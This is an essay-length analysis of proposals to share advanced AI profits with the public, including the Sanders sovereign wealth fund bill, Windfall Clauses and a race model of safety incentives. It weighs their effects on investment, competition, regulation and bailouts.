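In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine raise a problem that applies to taxes, donations and public funds alike. They compare advanced AI to oil. Governments that depend on taxes from workers and businesses have reason to educate people and keep them healthy, while governments that depend on oil can more easily neglect them. Drago and Laine argue that if AI did most valuable work, powerful companies and states would no longer need ordinary people and would have little incentive to look after them.

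They therefore doubt that a universal basic income would be enough, because people would depend on payments from institutions that had nothing to gain by continuing them. Suppose an economy produces $30 trillion a year and workers account for 60% of that. A one-month general strike would cost about $1.5 trillion, far more than the $350 billion a year that Sanders's proposed dividend would cost. If workers accounted for only 5%, the same strike would cost $125 billion, and a government that wanted to end the dividend might accept the strike.

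*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues more broadly that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not function without human workers, soldiers, officials and audiences. As AI replaces people in these roles, those institutions could drift away from what people want, even if no one plans it and no AI system rebels. Losses in one area would also weaken people in others. For example, someone without an income has less means to influence politics.

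Some evidence supports the comparison with oil, but economists and political scientists disagree about how to read it. In 2001 Michael Ross found that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. This suggests that the institutions a country has when the money arrives matter a great deal.

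People can also keep an income without being able to strike. About 70 million Americans receive Social Security, the public pension and disability programme, and most no longer work. Politicians protect these payments because the recipients vote and because younger people expect to need them. Drago and Laine could reply that a government still depends on younger people's work and taxes. No country has yet reached the point where nearly everyone's labour is unnecessary, so nobody can test which explanation would hold.

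### Votes, shares and constitutional rights

Political votes would help people keep a dividend as long as elections remained fair. A party that abolished a payment to every household would probably lose. But a legislature can cut a payment gradually, as Alaska's has, and a government that no longer needed its citizens' cooperation would risk less by ignoring an election result. Votes protect people best when many independent people count them, report on them and enforce the outcome.

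Shares give people a legal claim, so they don't have to win the money again in every budget. How strong that claim is depends on the votes attached to the shares. In the earlier example, a public fund with half the income but 26% of the votes could not force the company to pay a dividend if the founders preferred to keep the money. Shareholders can also lose their leverage. Companies usually treat investors well partly because they may want to sell more shares, but a company that paid for everything from its own profits would not need them.

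The Sovereign Automation Fund that O'Keefe and colleagues discussed would give everyone votes they could not sell. That would stop rich people from buying up the votes, but it would not make people use them. Small American investors cast votes for only about 30% of their shares. If most of the fund's voters did not vote, an organised minority or the fund's managers could still dominate.

A constitutional right to a share of AI income would be the hardest to repeal. It would also be extremely hard to pass in the United States, where an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states. Even after it passed, it would depend on officials to carry it out. South Africa's constitution includes a right to housing. The country's Constitutional Court upheld that right in 2000 in a case brought by Irene Grootboom, who lived in a shack, but she still had not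 received a house when she died in 2008.

All these protections rely on courts, police and officials to enforce them. They help mainly by requiring many people to agree before anyone can stop the payments. This is a reason to adopt them while people still have the leverage to demand them, similar to O'Keefe and colleagues' argument for signing the Clause early. It is also a reason to combine them, for example by giving citizens a fund with voting shares and protecting its payments in the constitution.

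Drago and Laine would rather stop people from losing their leverage in the first place. They want stronger democratic institutions and AI that makes individuals more productive and remains under their control. Someone who earned a living with her own AI system would depend less on a dividend. But this would work only if people added something that a company's fully automated system could not provide more cheaply.

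People outside the country where an AI company is based would have the least power. Under a Windfall Clause, a farmer in Malawi might receive money from an American company but could not vote for Congress or the company's directors. If the payments stopped, the farmer would have to rely on the organization distributing the money to sue, probably in a foreign court.

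## Effects on investment, competition and safety

Any scheme to share AI profits reduces what somebody expects to earn from building AI, so it may change how much people invest, where they invest and how carefully companies develop their systems. Opponents of compulsory public ownership expect severe damage. R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* contrasts AI with oil, which finances most sovereign wealth funds. It argues that oil is in the ground whatever the government does, but somebody has to create AI systems, and fewer people will try if the state takes half.

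Under the Sanders bill, S. 4825, gross receipts determine which companies must contribute, but those companies issue new shares and keep their cash. The loss falls on shareholders, and it affects investment by lowering the returns they expect. The same article misreads the bill as a tax on gross receipts that would take money companies need for research.

### A start-up near the threshold

Suppose a robotics start-up has sales of $190 million a year and investors value it at ten times its sales, or $1.9 billion. If sales grow to $210 million, the company is worth $2.1 billion, but it has crossed the bill's $200 million threshold and the Treasury receives half of its shares. Growth of about a tenth has therefore reduced the value of the original owners' shares by $850 million, to $1.05 billion, and the owners will not recover that loss until sales reach $380 million.

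A start-up that expects to reach $5 billion in sales will not hold them at $199 million to avoid the levy, since half of a $50 billion company is worth far more than all of a $2 billion one. The threshold mainly discourages growth among companies that expect to stay medium-sized. They might turn customers away or sell themselves to a larger company. A larger company that had already paid the levy could buy such a start-up with cash, without issuing any shares, so the founders would get the full $1.9 billion price. The levy could therefore leave the industry more concentrated. Dividing the start-up in two would not help its owners avoid the levy, because the U.S. Senate text adds together the sales of businesses under common control.

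Legislators could remove the sudden loss by taking half of only the part of the company that corresponds to sales above $200 million. At $210 million in sales, the public would own about 2.4% of the start-up, and the other owners would always gain from further growth. The 2020 windfall schedule avoids sudden jumps in a similar way.

A smoother levy would still discourage some early investors. Suppose a $10 million investment has a 10% chance of becoming a stake worth $150 million and is otherwise lost. It returns $15 million on average. If a levy took half of the successful stake, the average return would fall to $7.5 million, less than the investment. A 50% cash-flow tax with refunds would not have this effect, because the state would also pay half the cost of the investment.

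For the largest companies, the duty to separate their AI business may matter more than the levy. R Street points out that separation would end the internal subsidies that pay for much of their AI work. Alphabet finances data centres with advertising revenue, but it would have little reason to fund a business it could no longer own. The separated business would have to borrow or sell shares, and the Treasury would get a free share for each one sold.

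### Leaving the country

An existing American company could not easily escape the levy by moving abroad, because the bill would usually still treat it as American. The main exception is for companies with substantial business in their new country. Rules like these can deter companies from moving. In April 2016 the drug company Pfizer abandoned a $160 billion merger that would have made it an Irish company, two days after the Treasury tightened its rules on such moves.

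Founders could avoid these rules by starting new companies in London or Toronto. The bill covers "any corporation or partnership" with enough AI sales and makes no exception for foreign ones, but a company with few American assets could refuse to issue the shares. The United States is therefore more likely to lose future companies than existing ones. Nobody knows how many it would lose, because there is little experience with such a large levy on a growing industry.

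### Whether investors would believe it happens once

Supporters reply that a levy on past gains cannot deter investments already made. Suppose a company with 100 shares worth $1 billion each issues 100 new shares to pay the levy. Each share is then worth $500 million. Someone who buys a share the next day pays half as much for a claim to half as much profit, so the rate of return is unchanged. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that a statute would give companies more predictable rules than private deals with a president. They cite the executive branch forcing Anthropic to take its Fable model offline.

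But a later government could use the same argument for a second levy, because the next generation of data centres will also be a past investment once investors have paid for it. Suppose investors want a 10% return and see a 3% chance each year of losing another half of their shares. They expect to lose 1.5% a year, so they will finance only projects that return about 11.5% or more. Economists call this a time-inconsistency problem because a government does best by promising to leave existing capital alone, but is then tempted to break the promise.

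Past levies give investors some reason for doubt. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen studied one-time levies on wealth and found that they usually failed, because long political debates gave owners time to move their money abroad. Japan's levy after the Second World War succeeded, but the country was under military occupation. In 1997, a new British government raised about £5 billion through a smaller levy on privatised utilities. It based each company's bill on profits from the first years after privatisation, which the companies could no longer change.

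Congress could copy Britain by taxing only companies that were above the threshold on a past date. That would exempt the robotics start-up, but also any future company that grew as large as OpenAI. S. 4825 would instead apply to each new company within 90 days of its qualifying, so new investors could not assume that the tax would fall only on companies that had already qualified.

Lower investment is not always bad. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that companies may innovate too eagerly when other people bear much of the harm, and that sharing the gains matters more than encouraging further innovation when AI profits are already enormous. These arguments are stronger for a race to build dangerous systems than for the robotics start-up.

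### If only some companies sign a Windfall Clause

A voluntary contract has a different problem, because investors can choose a company that has not signed. The 2020 report describes this as a serious concern, since it would put more public-spirited companies at a disadvantage. Under the report's payment schedule, the disadvantage would be small. Suppose a tenth of a company's expected value comes from the chance of a $5 trillion profit, of which the company would owe 15.5% if it signed. Signing then reduces its expected value by less than 2%. The reduction would be larger under a stricter schedule, or if investors came to think a windfall likely.

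O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company could give the distributor shares instead of cash. When the company later needed money, it could sell new investors preferred shares, which have first claim on windfall profits. Those investors would lose nothing to the Clause, so the company could raise money on the same terms as its rivals.

This protection reduces the amount the distributor can claim. If a company earned $1 trillion and had promised the first $600 billion to preferred shareholders, a distributor with a tenth of the ordinary shares could claim $40 billion instead of $100 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the company might have to amend its charter, and that the Clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates perverse incentives.

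### A model of companies in a race

Bova and colleagues ask whether a Windfall Clause could make companies more careful. They extend a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which several companies compete to build a transformative AI system. Each company has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a company's score is its capability minus its safety, and the company with the highest score wins.

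The winner's safety is also the probability of avoiding a disaster. If there is a disaster, everyone gets nothing. Otherwise the winner gets a prize worth 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much a company minds losing. A company with an *e* of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

When companies know one another's capabilities, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. Let *s* be the leader's safety and Δ its lead in capability over the second company. To overtake, the second company must reduce its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and that is also about what it can then expect to win. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It has no reason to overtake as long as:

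*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/*e*), or 1 if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

A Windfall Clause makes the winner donate a fraction τ of the prize. Every company, whether it wins or loses, values a donated dollar at 1 − *d* dollars. Winning is now worth less, and losing is less painful because some of the prize goes to causes the loser also values. The effect on safety is the same as if enmity had fallen from *e* to:

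*e* × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*)

The next table continues the example and assumes that companies value a donated dollar at 80 cents.

| Share of the prize donated | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Second company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 15.5% | 54% | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 28% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| About 65% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

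In the model, even the leader does best by giving away about 65% of the prize, because a safe victory is worth much more to it than a dangerous one. But the 2020 schedule would take only 15.5% of a $5 trillion profit, which would reduce the risk from 60% to 54%. It would take less than 1% of a $1 trillion profit and barely change the risk. The model's most encouraging results therefore apply to clauses far stricter than the 2020 one.

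In the model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company can gain by staying out while the others are bound. Companies have the most reason to join when the race is most dangerous, for example when competitors are numerous or closely matched. If they sign before anyone knows who is ahead, only pledging the whole prize guarantees full safety. In the paper's standard case of two companies, both would agree to pledge the whole prize if they valued a donated dollar at about 60 cents or more.

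Bova and colleagues also conclude that companies would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead. This is too optimistic when the leader is far ahead. Such a company would be fully safe without the clause, so by signing it would give up part of the prize and gain nothing. In the standard case, where capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of such a large lead is (1 − 0.5/2)², or 56%. The company that owed the money would therefore often wish it had not signed.

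All of this is theory, not evidence of how companies behave. The model assumes a single winner, one decision about safety, a disaster that hurts every company equally and a contract that everyone honours. The model also requires every competitor to sign, so one unwilling developer in China or the United States could prevent the clause from taking effect.

The results also depend on how much companies care about good causes. In the example, the leader would reject every version of the clause if it valued a donated dollar at less than 29 cents. If the winner chose the recipients, as Larks fears, the losing companies might dislike the donations more than they would dislike the winner keeping the money, which could make the race more dangerous.

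### Regulating a company and profiting from it

A government that owns shares in AI companies profits from the companies it regulates. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, the tax scholar Avi-Yonah (2026) quotes two former officials who asked whether policymakers with a stake in Intel would act "as national stewards or as corporate shareholders". The same question would apply to a regulator deciding whether OpenAI may release a new model if the government owned shares in OpenAI.

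Corporate tax already gives the government a financial interest in AI profits. If a safety rule reduces taxable profits by $10 billion, a 21% tax raises $2.1 billion less. A 5% public stake in after-tax profits would add about $0.4 billion to the public's loss, and a 50% stake would add almost $4 billion. The public would then bear about 25% of the lost profit with the small stake and about 60% with the large one, compared with 21% through tax alone.

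A 5% stake would change the government's financial motives very little, but it could distort competition if only some companies gave shares. A government that owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic would gain whenever OpenAI won customers from Anthropic. Owning half of every large AI company would give the government less reason to favour one over another, but a much stronger interest in the profits of the whole industry.

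Some evidence suggests that governments are lenient towards businesses they own. In 2016 the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found that publicly owned power plants and water utilities in the United States broke environmental laws more often than private ones. Regulators were also less likely to penalise the public ones. Many of these utilities belong to cities, so the comparison with a federal fund is imperfect.

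Avi-Yonah thinks the main advantage of a public stake is regulatory, and proposes giving the government a golden share in the leading AI companies. A government that held only a golden share could veto dangerous decisions without losing money, but it would have to raise income for the public another way, such as through a tax.

### Whether public votes could slow AI down

When his Senate office announced the bill, Sanders said the public must be able to "slow it down". If the public elected half of a company's directors, those directors could refuse to approve a new data centre or an expensive training run. They would need at least one other director's agreement to order managers to stop work already under way or to dismiss the chief executive.

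The dividend would create pressure in the opposite direction. R Street expects presidents to push companies for quick results before elections so that voters get the payments they were promised. The bill would make this worse by tying each year's payment to the fund's average market value that year. If a hasty product release raised share prices by 20% for the year, Congress could spend $420 billion instead of $350 billion. Alaska reduces this temptation by using a five-year average to calculate how much it can draw from its oil fund.

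Avi-Yonah points out that voters might also blame the government if a company it partly owned caused serious harm. That would give a president a reason to be cautious. But the pressure to speed up would probably be stronger in most years, because the dividend arrives every year, while a disaster may never happen or may happen under a later president.

A law that applied to every developer would be a more reliable way to slow AI than votes at individual companies. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed such a law, a bill to ban data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe. R Street finds it strange that Sanders expects $7 trillion from an industry he wants to halt. The two bills are compatible if safety comes first, but supporters would have to tell voters that the dividend might be much smaller.

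### One owner on every board

A shareholder with directors at every AI company could discourage the companies from competing. Suppose a price cut would earn one company an extra $10 billion and cost its rival $12 billion. The first company's private shareholders want the cut. A fund that owns half of each company would gain $5 billion and lose $6 billion, so it would rather keep prices high. A fund with 5% of each has the same preference but too few votes to have much influence.

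American Action Forum notes that the Clayton Act, a US competition law, generally forbids one person to be a director of two competing companies. The group doubts that anyone could enforce the bill's own ban on coordinating rivals, because all the fund's directors would share the same goals and tend to vote alike.

Evidence is mixed on whether common ownership, in which the same investors hold shares in competing companies, reduces competition. Investment managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard legally hold shares in this way. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that overlapping ownership had raised American air fares by 3% to 7%, but researchers who later re-examined the data found no effect. These managers usually hold much less than half of an airline and do not appoint its directors, so a public fund would have far more influence.

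Weaker competition could improve safety. An owner of half of every company cares less about which one wins, which corresponds to low enmity in the model. But slowing one developer does little if its rivals carry on, and the bill's ban might stop the commission from delaying several similar AI models together. Congress could solve this by letting the commission coordinate safety measures but not prices.

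### Who bears the losses

Sanders's Senate office says that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. Taxpayers would lose no purchase money under his plan, but a fund that paid $62.5 billion for 5% of OpenAI at the November valuation would lose $50 billion if the share price fell by 80%.

Governments are often tempted to buy after prices have risen. In May 2026 the US government announced $2 billion of stakes in nine quantum-computing companies. One of them was Rigetti, whose market value had roughly quadrupled since it listed in 2022, according to an Economist report that Avi-Yonah quotes. A fund that buys gradually, as Bruenig proposes, is less likely to invest all its money at the peak.

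Avi-Yonah answers that a government can wait for prices to recover instead of selling at a loss. He gives General Motors as an example of a stake that a government could eventually sell at a gain, but the Treasury sold that stake at a loss. Shares in a company that fails completely never recover, and even shares in a profitable company can take decades. Cisco, which made much of the equipment for the early internet, stayed profitable but did not regain its March 2000 share price until December 2025.

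A public stake might also make lenders expect the government to rescue the company if it got into trouble. Suppose a company would have to pay 8% interest on $100 billion of debt because it might fail. If lenders believe the government would save it, they may accept 6%, which would save the company $2 billion a year. The company could then borrow more and take bigger risks, while taxpayers would bear part of the risk.

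S. 4825 bans bailouts with the fund's own money, but Congress could still rescue a company with other money. R Street compares this with the mortgage companies that Congress created. Their debt carried a statement that the government did not guarantee it, yet in 2008 the Treasury rescued the two largest, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and eventually put in about $190 billion.

Governments also rescue companies in which they own no shares, as they did with many banks in the same crisis, so a very large AI company might get help with or without a public stake. But a government that owned half the company would find it harder to refuse, because a collapse would end payments to voters. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring shareholders, including the public fund, to lose their whole investment and lenders to take losses before the government put in any money.
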